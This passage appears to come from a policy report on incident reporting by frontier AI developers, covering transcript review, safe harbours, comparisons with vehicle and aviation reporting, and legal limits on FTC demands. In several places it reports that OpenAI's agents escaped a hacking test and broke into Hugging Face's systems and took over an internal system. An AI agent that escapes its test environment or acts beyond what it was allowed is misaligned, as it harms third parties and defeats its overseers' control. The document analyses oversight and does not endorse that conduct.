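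Neither remedy fixes an obsolete definition of who has to report, but a legislature can let an agency revise it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the EU, where the Commission can update the AI Act's compute thresholds and add new benchmarks without full parliamentary approval. An agency can act sooner than a legislature, but it can also exempt a favoured company or expand its own reach. A law can reduce that risk by listing the factors the agency must consider and requiring it to publish its reasons. American courts now defer less to an agency's interpretation of a vague statute, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses, so Congress or a state legislature would do better to grant the power to revise explicitly.

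An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a definition they might otherwise neglect. But if they cannot agree on a replacement, the reporting duty could lapse just as models become more dangerous. It would be safer for only the threshold to expire, with the agency required to set a new one or formally readopt the old one every year. Estimates of efficiency gains are too uncertain to justify a law that cuts the threshold automatically each year. A threefold yearly cut could be much too slow or unnecessary.

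### Reading the answers

The age of the information also depends on how quickly officials can read it. During the week that investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised board. An official who spent one minute on each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 40-hour weeks. Ten officials would need nearly three weeks, and many files would take much longer than a minute. The three investigators were at OpenAI for six days. Even if they worked eight hours a day and divided the material, they would have had about seven seconds for each item, so they cannot have read everything closely.

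A company-wide search covers far too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic scanned 481 million in its wider review, and reading them at one minute per transcript would take about 4,000 people a full working year. Random sampling would not solve this, because serious incidents are rare. In its July search, Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, and a random sample would need about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

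An agency therefore needs software, probably including AI models, that can search transcripts for particular behaviour. It should run these tools on its own secure computers and avoid relying only on a model made by the company under examination. Officials could test the search by adding transcripts of known incidents and counting how many it finds. Because printouts would be nearly useless for this work, they would also need records in a format that software can read, with times, tool commands and the identity of each agent intact.

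The agency also needs people who can judge what the software finds. A security engineer can tell whether an agent entered a real system or a simulated one, and an evaluation specialist can tell whether a company tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. The FTC has some technical staff in its Office of Technology, which wrote the partnership report, but that report was about contracts and competition. The EU AI Office would have about eight people per company if all its existing and planned safety and monitoring staff worked on the roughly ten companies that received its safety questions.

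An agency with so few people should ask for material in stages. It could first request totals, lists of tests and a description of how the company searched its records, and then demand full transcripts for the most worrying events. Companies would have to keep the underlying records in the meantime, and a few months would be too short, since Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August.

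## Whether to punish or protect companies that report

A candid incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that such a report could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to people trying to prevent the next incident. If OpenAI published a complete account of the alerts its staff received in May and June 2026, other developers could learn which alerts deserve a response, but anyone suing over the Hugging Face break-in could also use it to argue that the company had been warned.

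A legal duty to report may not overcome this problem. Suppose a company finds an incident that nobody else has noticed, and reporting it would cost *L* in fines and damages. If the company stays silent, there is a probability *p* that someone finds out anyway, and then it pays *L* plus a fine *F* for concealment. A company that cared only about money would report if *L* < *p*(*F* + *L*), which means *F* has to exceed *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine has to be more than nine times *L*. With California's maximum of $1 million per violation, such a company would report only incidents that would cost it less than about $111,000 to disclose.

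The calculation is too pessimistic, because real companies also care about their reputations and many employees would refuse to hide a break-in. But the chance of discovery can be low, as OpenAI's strategy chief conceded about the Medicare breach.

Legislators can encourage companies to report by increasing the fine for concealment, making discovery more likely, or reducing the consequences of an honest report. A safe harbour reduces those consequences by limiting penalties or liability for a company that meets set conditions, such as prompt reporting. It also makes a company more willing to search its old transcripts, because reporting what it finds is less risky. A fine for concealment does not encourage that search, since a company that never searches has nothing to conceal.

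### Four kinds of protection

People who call for "protecting" companies that report may mean any of four things, and each leaves different risks in place.

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still happen | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The agency releasing the report to the public | The agency can act on it | California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law |
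| Immunity from penalty | A fine or suspension for the reported violation | Victims can sue, and other agencies may act | The aviation regulator waives some penalties for pilots who report |
| Limit on use as evidence | Lawyers relying on the report in a case | Lawyers can prove the same facts with other evidence | Courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages |
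| Immunity from private suits | Victims recovering their losses | Regulators and prosecutors can act | A 2015 law shields companies from suits over properly sharing data on cyber threats |

Making a company's report to the government inadmissible in court protects the company less than it might seem. If OpenAI's report were inadmissible, a plaintiff could still ask a court to order the company to produce its transcripts. The best argument for this protection is that it removes a reason to write vague reports and does not hide what happened.

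Immunity from private suits is the hardest of the four to justify. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair the damage from an attack it did nothing to invite, and if OpenAI were immune, Hugging Face would have to pay for that work itself. Immunity would also contradict the White House task force, which told companies in October to compensate those they had harmed.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers AI developers little help. CNA reports that it protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules, and that it was due to expire in December 2026. Congress wrote it for companies defending their networks, not for developers whose own agents break into somebody else's network.

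### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road vehicle regulator, runs a compulsory reporting scheme that gives companies very little protection. On 29 June 2021 it ordered 108 makers and operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes. It used its existing power to investigate possible safety defects instead of writing a new regulation, and it got emergency clearance from the White House budget office to send the same questions to so many companies. The FTC would need that office's approval for a 6(b) study with ten or more recipients, and NHTSA's experience suggests that approval need not take months.

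The order covers self-driving vehicles and ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that need an attentive driver. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot avoid reporting because the software handed control back to the driver just before the collision. The company also does not have to decide whether the software was at fault, a question that can delay a report for weeks.

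Under the original scheme, a company had one day to report a serious crash after learning of it, and had to send an update by the tenth day. A crash was serious if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle was towed, or a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. Companies reported less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles once a month. NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The last amendment gave companies five days instead of one, dropped driver-assistance crashes that counted as serious only because a vehicle was towed, and limited the monthly reports to crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage. California allows 15 days for reporting AI incidents.

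NHTSA's first release of data, in June 2022, listed 522 crashes, of which 392 involved driver-assistance systems and 130 involved self-driving vehicles. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares this total with the 42 crashes involving such systems that NHTSA investigated between 2016 and 2021, and credits the mandatory reporting order with much of the increase. The paper dates the 522 crashes to the period from July 2021 to May 2023, but NHTSA's data ended in May 2022, so the reports probably came in about twice as fast as the paper's dates imply. The comparison is uneven, however, because the 522 include every crash that companies reported, while the 42 include only those that NHTSA chose to investigate.

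The data cannot show whose system is safest. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in the first release, partly because its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Many other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the numbers for how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far they drove, that some crashes appeared more than once, and that the reports could be incomplete or unverified. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information. Tesla has done so routinely, so outsiders can see other data about those crashes but not the description of what happened.

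AI incident counts would have the same defects, so an order would have to require AI companies to report the number of agent runs along with the number of incidents.

### Cruise's incomplete reports

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported a crash by the deadline but misled the agency by leaving out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, another car hit the pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet.

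In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and accepted at least two years of closer supervision. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. California's utilities regulator had already fined it $112,500 for withholding information. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent billions.

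Losing its driverless permits hurt Cruise much more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them three weeks after the crash, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. No American agency licenses AI developers, so none could suspend a developer's license over a misleading report.

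The federal penalties against Cruise were for its reports, not for running over the pedestrian. A regulator that treats the reporting separately from the accident gives a company a reason to be honest about a bad accident, because the company can still control what it reports. Cruise also had video of the whole event, and the case shows why a written summary is not enough. An AI developer has transcripts, and an early duty to preserve them and hand over the relevant ones would make it much harder to leave out the most damaging details.

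### Voluntary reports from pilots

American aviation has a second kind of scheme, which grew out of a crash that a report could have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain because the crew misunderstood the air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a similar position in 2026, when the testing firm Irregular ran faulty tests for both.

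The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has taken reports since 1976 from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. NASA's analysts read each report, contact the author if they need to, and then remove names and other identifying details. They return the part of the form with the author's name on it, which serves as a receipt.

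FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for those about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for instance from radar, it will waive the penalty under certain conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
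- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA waives only the fine or suspension. It can still record the violation, so a careless pilot cannot use the programme to keep a clean record.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year and has received more than two million since the programme began. It does not verify most of them, and several people may report the same event. Because reporting is voluntary, the numbers cannot show how common a problem is. They are at best a minimum, and a rise may mean only that more people chose to report. Pilots also have more reason to file when they suspect that a controller noticed their mistake, so the sample over-represents errors that somebody else saw.

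The FAA's separate programme for companies fits AI developers better in some respects. An airline that discloses its own inadvertent violation can receive a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty. To qualify, it must tell the FAA immediately after detecting the problem and before the agency learns of it elsewhere, stop the conduct at once, and carry out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

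### What would work for a handful of AI developers

Anonymity will not protect AI companies the way it protects pilots. NASA can usually disguise the author of a report by removing a name, a date and a flight number, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. The United States has so few frontier developers that, in July 2026, readers would have known which one was behind an anonymous report of agents escaping from a hacking test and breaking into a company that hosts AI models. Editors could remove enough detail to hide the developer, but the report might then no longer explain how the agents escaped. Protection for AI companies therefore has to come mainly from rules about what officials may do with a report from a company they can identify.

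Anonymity could still help individual employees. An engineer who described an alert that colleagues dismissed would be one of several thousand staff, although the company might work out who had been on call. Aviation's waiver would not help the engineer, who has no licence for a regulator to suspend. The engineer fears retaliation from the employer, and legal protection against that would help more than a safe harbour.

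The conditions for waiving a penalty are easier to adapt to AI. The table applies three of them to events from 2026, counting notice to the victim as the report and serious harm as an accident.

| Condition | False homicide tip | Medicare breach | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | Yes | Yes | Probably, though OpenAI had seen earlier warnings |
| No serious harm | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
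| Reported within ten days of discovery | Yes, after nine days | No, after at least 29 days | Yes, after about one day |

Anthropic would have kept its protection for the homicide tip with a day to spare, while OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Medicare case because it waited. OpenAI acted quickly after it traced the Hugging Face break-in, but a sensible scheme would still let a regulator penalise it for its earlier conduct. A prompt report should not excuse a company for resuming its tests after agents had taken over one of its internal systems.

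The five-year condition makes little sense for a company that runs millions of agent sessions. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unintended actions, and a developer with that many incidents would use up its one chance almost immediately. A rule borrowed from the airlines' programme would work better. A company would keep its protection as long as it fixed each kind of failure, and lose it if the same failure happened again after it had promised a fix. Without this condition, a developer could run careless tests indefinitely and keep its immunity by reporting the incidents.

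The scheme would borrow from NHTSA's order by naming the companies that must report, requiring reports regardless of fault, and setting deadlines according to severity. Reporting would be compulsory. The scheme would punish silence and false statements severely, but treat inadvertent failures leniently if the company reports them in time. A regulator can apply it to five companies as readily as to 108.

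### Proposals for combining the two

Dixon and Frase's paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, makes the fullest early case for mixing compulsory and voluntary reporting of AI incidents. They propose compulsory reports for a defined set of incidents, voluntary reports from companies and individuals on anything outside it, and a third channel for the public. A single federal framework would set minimum requirements for all three so that officials could combine the data. They also want an independent board, like the National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate the most significant incidents, and suggest exploring an equivalent of a flight recorder for AI systems.

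Much of their evidence comes from hospitals. New York State's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The ratio of about 63 to one exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary system was meant only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. But this narrower definition probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

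Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with helping to reduce operations on the wrong patient or body part. These fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, after the state introduced new procedures, but a drop that small could easily be chance. The hospital figures are therefore much better evidence that requiring reports gets hospitals to file them than that the reports prevent harm.

The paper does not propose immunity for companies that report. It argues that a voluntary reporting channel could reduce resistance to a compulsory one, but it gives companies no assurance about how officials would use the information they volunteer. The proposed investigation board could provide some of that assurance if it had no power to impose fines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes later work by Hoffman and Frase as recommending that governments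 also mandate the format of reports.

Newer proposals deal with incentives more directly. The think tank GovAI, in *Improving frontier AI incident reporting regimes*, recommends covering near-misses as well as incidents and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports, according to Hoefer. A company has the least reason to volunteer an event that hurt nobody and no outsider saw, so extending the rules to near-misses without offering anything in return would mostly produce silence or very cautiously worded reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments could offer liability protection or "good faith" credits to companies that disclose near-misses. A credit could reduce a later fine, rewarding disclosure without guaranteeing immunity.

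A safe harbour is of little use to a company that faces no penalty for failing to report, and many governments have not established such a penalty. The mapping study looked at twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found only three provisions that set both a deadline for reporting a serious incident and a consequence for missing it. Two of the three originated in the EU.

The United States has already combined compulsion with protection in cybersecurity. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to require reports of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 hours. The act generally stops regulators from penalising a company based on information obtained solely from its report, and it keeps the report itself out of court. Regulators and victims can still build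 a case from other evidence, and CISA can subpoena a company that does not report.

That is probably the best template for AI incidents, with one change. Unlike a company attacked by criminals, which is a victim, a developer whose agent attacked somebody may be at fault. AI legislation should therefore let a regulator use a report to order repairs or stop a dangerous test, even if it could not use the report to impose a fine. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues for tying cyber reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. If AI reports are meant to prevent the next incident, a regulator would gain very little from one it could not act on.

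### The proposal of 12 November

The Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November and recommended leniency for some companies that report cybersecurity incidents. Press accounts differ on which companies it meant.

According to the Reuters report that CNA carried, Emil Michael, a vice chair, talked about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and the task force separately discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. In the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise reported that the task force was urging regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

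By contrast, Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which is based on Bloomberg's reporting, says the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. It says the task force asked agencies to limit liability for such incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, and presents this as a retreat from the threats made in October.

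The relief was almost certainly meant for organisations that had been attacked, because the task force's reasoning makes sense only for them. Geller quotes its statement that the risks had changed for organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which fits a bank with an outdated firewall but not the developer of the agent that got through it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also says the liability limits were for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed official describing a closed meeting at which Michael also discussed reporting protocols for AI companies, so the two topics would have been easy to confuse.

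The accounts overlap. According to Newsroom America, the task force wanted at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. An AI company can also be a victim, as Hugging Face was in July and as a developer would be if hackers stole its model weights. Both could plausibly qualify. As the developer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could qualify only if agencies read the recommendation far more broadly than its reasoning supports.

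If the same agent broke into a bank in December, the bank could therefore expect leniency for reporting the attack, while the developer would have no such assurance if it reported the same attack. This difference has some justification, because incidents are more likely to become known when victims feel safe reporting them, and that makes it riskier for the developer to stay silent. But leniency also weakens the pressure on victims to keep up with the threat, and a company that had neglected its security for years could blame AI for a break-in that any competent hacker could have managed.

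The recommendation that federal agencies hold back also cannot bind state attorneys general or prevent customers from suing. Broader protection would probably meet resistance. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy group EPIC objects to a Senate proposal that would limit major technology companies' liability and states' authority to enforce the law against them. EPIC argues that the rapid spread of AI makes this a bad time for such limits.

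### The FTC chairman's two roles

Andrew Ferguson helps lead the task force that demands incident reports and chairs the agency investigating the companies expected to write them. He also attended the 12 November meeting, according to Shorouk News, so he took part in a discussion about protecting companies that report. At the time, his staff were preparing to question Anthropic's executives under oath.

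There is no public evidence that the FTC has used a report to the task force against a company. Anthropic and OpenAI published much of what they had found, so the FTC could learn about it without an inside source. The difficulty will come with events the public does not yet know about. A lawyer advising a developer on whether to tell the task force about a near-miss would have to assume that the FTC's chairman might read the report. The lawyer would sensibly advise the company to disclose only what it was clearly obliged to, in as few words as possible.

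National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the Justice Department's own task force organises the department's civil and criminal enforcement involving AI and is also its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. A developer that remembered what happened to Cruise would take particular care over any statement that might reach prosecutors. That care can make reports more accurate, but it can also delay them while lawyers check every sentence.

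Ferguson could help arrange a promise that the FTC would not seek penalties on the basis of a prompt report, and he is well placed to see that his agency honours it. The Commission could put this promise in a public policy statement. The statement would work best if it also described what companies would lose by staying silent. It should not apply to the current investigation, which the FTC opened before any promise existed. However, the statement could be withdrawn by a future Commission and would not bind the Justice Department or the states.

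The aviation regulator dealt with the same mistrust in the 1970s by having NASA receive the reports instead. NIST is the obvious candidate for that role in AI. It has technical staff, it cannot fine AI companies, and the federal guidance of October 2026 already creates channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with NIST, NSA and CISA. A written rule would have to stop those agencies from passing identifiable reports to the FTC or prosecutors, with exceptions for serious harm and deliberate deception. Officials could still warn a victim without opening a case against the developer.

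Only Congress could make such a rule binding on every federal and state enforcer, and its members have different priorities. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when those models are misused. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats who take control of Congress in January have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. It also describes a redrafted bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting. A bill that extended the duty to near-misses and added new liability, without protecting prompt reports, would raise *L* for the events that outsiders are least likely to discover.

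## Legal limits on compulsion and the protection of disclosed information

A developer can go to court to challenge a regulator's demand for information. American courts rarely side with a company whose only objection is that the agency has no evidence against it. They are more receptive when an agency asks for far more than it needs, when a law forces a company to make public statements, or when officials seem to be punishing a company for something it said. Once the agency has the information, different laws determine who else can get it.

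### What a court asks before it enforces a demand

The leading case concerned salt. The FTC had ordered 20 salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and the companies had filed reports showing that they complied. About four years later, the agency used Section 6(b) to demand much more detailed reports. It had no evidence that anyone had gone back to the old practices, and two companies refused to answer. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), the justices sided with the FTC. They compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a violation or "just because it wants assurance that it is not" happening. Even "official curiosity" could justify a request. A court should enforce the demand if it meets three conditions:

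- The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
- The demand is not too indefinite.
- The information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

The Court also expected companies to try to negotiate with the agency before complaining to a judge, which neither salt producer had done. It noted that corporations have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. Anthropic therefore could not withhold its records on the ground that they might incriminate the company, though an Anthropic executive could refuse to answer a question that might incriminate him personally.

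Courts had been much more suspicious of such demands a generation earlier. In an investigation that the Senate had requested, the FTC asked tobacco companies for a full year of letters and telegrams exchanged with their wholesale customers. In *FTC v. American Tobacco Co* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the demand because the FTC could investigate only alleged antitrust violations at the Senate's request, and the Senate had alleged none. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, doubted that Congress had meant to authorise "fishing expeditions into private papers", but did not decide whether it could.

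The 1950 decision dismissed "no fishing expeditions" as a "colorful and nostalgic slogan", but it still cited the tobacco case for the rule that a demand is invalid if it is too sweeping and too unrelated to the inquiry. A developer could use that rule to challenge an order for every email about safety, but would have little success using it against an order for a list of safety tests.

The agency also needs a lawful purpose. In *Federal Trade Commission v. W Turner*, the FTC subpoenaed a man it had already ordered to stop certain practices, to find out whether he had enough money to be worth suing on behalf of consumers. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the subpoena.

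### How a sector-wide scheme fared

The best precedent for a sector-wide AI inquiry is the FTC's Line of Business programme. In August 1975 the agency ordered about 450 of the largest American manufacturers to report their 1974 revenues, costs, profits and assets, broken down by a common list of markets. It wanted to find markets with unusually high or low profits so that it could choose industries to investigate. A companion survey went to about 1,100 companies. The FTC received 180 motions to quash the Line of Business orders and 390 to quash the survey orders. It denied them and sued the companies that still refused to answer.

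In *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the FTC. The companies argued that *Morton Salt* did not apply because the FTC had been checking on particular companies in that case and was now collecting general statistics. The court replied that Section 6(b) does not require a theory of unlawful conduct. It measured relevance against the FTC's general purpose, which makes the test easy to pass for a study of an entire industry. It also held that the FTC did not have to conduct formal rulemaking first.

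The companies' complaints about cost also failed. For each survey, the trial judge had invited them to submit five affidavits and heard testimony from the people who wrote them. Even the highest estimates were trivial compared with the companies' operating budgets. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, a relevant request is presumed reasonable unless answering it threatens to disrupt or unduly hinder the company's normal operations. A frontier developer would struggle to show that reporting on tests it has already run poses such a threat.

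Nine of the companies were already defending against FTC charges and objected that the agency's lawyers might use their survey answers against them. The court held that this objection concerned how the FTC could use the information and did not excuse the companies from providing it. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably get the same response if they objected to a 6(b) order on the ground that the FTC is already investigating them.

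The agency won, but about three years passed between the orders and the appeals court's decision, far too long for evaluation results to stay current. The ruling also did not show that the programme was worthwhile. When the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, approved the form for a fourth time in 1979, it noted that the FTC would soon have four complete rounds of data and should begin comparing the programme's benefits with its costs.

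### An order for dangerous-capability evaluations

Suppose the FTC sends several frontier developers a 6(b) order requiring them to produce "all evaluations of dangerous capabilities conducted since 1 January 2025, and all documents relating to them."

The FTC probably has the authority to ask developers about their model testing. Section 6(b) covers a company's conduct and practices, and testing models is both. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the FTC may also use its investigative powers to find out whether the law needs to change, so the agency could study testing to advise Congress. The FTC should state that purpose in its order, or state that it is examining whether unsafe testing threatens consumers. An order that gave military planning as its only purpose would look more like the subpoena in the Turner case, because military planning is not part of the FTC's job.

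The demand's wording is easier to challenge than the legal authority behind it. "Dangerous capabilities" has no settled meaning and could cover ordinary programming tests, which also measure some of the skills a hacker needs. "All documents relating to them" could include hundreds of millions of transcripts, every chat message about a test and the test code itself. The starting date is the weakest objection, since the FTC's 2026 pricing study goes back further.

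The law also limits what counts as a report. One salt company warned that if the FTC won, it could make carmakers file automobiles as reports. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the power to demand reports stops considerably short of that, and it doubted that the order before it required companies to ship extensive files. A model's weights are much like the automobile, so although the FTC could use Section 6(b) to ask what a model did in a test, a demand for the model itself would probably fail.

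| Original wording | Likely objection | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| No stated purpose | The inquiry is outside the FTC's authority | "To study whether testing practices risk injury to consumers, and whether to recommend legislation" |
| "Dangerous capabilities" | Too indefinite | Finding or exploiting software flaws; helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; evading the developer's controls |
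| "All evaluations" | Includes thousands of routine automated tests | A list of every test series by name, date and model, with full results only for those that crossed a level the company had set or influenced a decision about training, internal use or release |
| "All documents relating to them" | Excessive burden, and not a report | Written answers about each listed result, including tools, effort, safeguards and scoring; the company preserves the underlying records |
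| Silent on weights and attack methods | Exposes trade secrets and dangerous details | Excludes weights, working attack code and weapons protocols; officials may ask to inspect specific records in a secure place |

A company could hide some results under the redraft, because its own staff decide which ones influenced a decision. The full list of tests reduces that risk. If the list showed a hacking test on an unreleased model in May and the company had reported no results from it, FTC staff would know to ask for them.

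A developer might still fight the narrower order to gain time. But it would have to explain to a judge why it could not list its own tests, and the judge could require it to answer the uncontested questions while the parties argued about the rest.

### Reports to a regulator and statements to the public

Compelled public statements raise a separate constitutional problem. The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, so a law that makes a developer publish information about its models regulates the developer's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of a challenge to such a law often depends on which of three tests the court applies.

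| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what somebody says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; laws rarely survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual disclosures about goods or services, though courts disagree on how widely it applies | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

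In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to add that they might still owe court costs. For years, most courts applied the lenient test from *Zauderer* to factual disclosures by businesses. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring certain notices from centres that discourage women from having abortions. It refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion was a controversial topic.

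Companies have since argued that many other topics are controversial too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. As Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the ruling, the judges suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing content policies. The law went further by making companies address politically charged categories that the state had chosen.

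A similar distinction between facts and opinions would help an AI law survive a legal challenge. A report that a model built working attacks on 14 of 20 software flaws is factual. A requirement to state whether a model "endangers society" would force a company to give an opinion on a disputed question in the government's words. A judgment that a model has reached a company's own danger threshold falls between the two. If the company has already made that judgment, a law can require it to disclose what it decided, much as the Ninth Circuit would have let California require disclosure of existing policies. California's SB 53 requires public summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk, a term the state defined, so it is somewhat more vulnerable to challenge than a law that required only test results.

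A confidential report to an agency carries less First Amendment risk than a public one, but it can still be challenged. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to write reports on the risks their products posed to children. The reports would have gone to the attorney general on request and stayed confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because the state was making companies give opinions about harmful content. That ruling poses much less risk to a rule that requires AI developers to report results, dates and decisions than to one that requires them to write about the risks of AI in general.

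### Rulings on AI transparency laws

The main test case so far is a lawsuit by xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. It challenged AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that xAI argued the law unconstitutionally forced it to speak. The company also argued that the law forced it to disclose trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

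On 4 March, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law. He regarded the summaries it requires as commercial speech because they help people compare models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning but had not shown that it was likely to. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* rightly warns against reading this as a ruling that the law is constitutional.

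Bernal also rejected xAI's argument that "high-level summary" was too vague, because the law follows it with a precise list of what to include. The list of three abilities in the redrafted FTC order should help the order against a similar challenge.

xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of the company and cited recent rulings in which their court upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. There is no public sign of a decision yet. If California wins, SB 53's public reports will be on firmer ground. They would not be entirely safe, since a summary of training data helps customers choose a product more directly than an assessment of catastrophic risk does. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency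 Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief that asks the court to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

No court appears to have ruled on whether SB 53's requirement to file incident reports violates the First Amendment. That requirement would be easier to defend than the one to publish summaries, because the reports go to a state office and contain a date and a plain description.

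### When a demand is retaliation

An agency can ask for relevant information and still break the law if it asks because it dislikes what the recipient said. In November 2023 Media Matters for America, a left-wing group that monitors the media, reported that X had placed companies' advertisements next to antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand with 20 categories of requests, including its editorial methods and its budgets. The group sued, and a federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025.

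In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to let the FTC enforce the demand during its appeal. A plaintiff claiming retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the government's action. The FTC disputed only the third element. The majority cited hostile comments by people chairman Andrew Ferguson had hired, and similar demands, which courts had already blocked, from two state attorneys general. The FTC had also omitted the explanation of the suspected violation that the law requires in a civil investigative demand.

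Companies normally have to wait for the FTC to sue before they can challenge a civil investigative demand in court. The D.C. Circuit let Media Matters sue first because the pending demand was already making its reporters censor themselves and driving away its partners. But the court stressed that the facts were probably unique and that the group still faced "daunting legal hurdles". The dissenting judge called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel.

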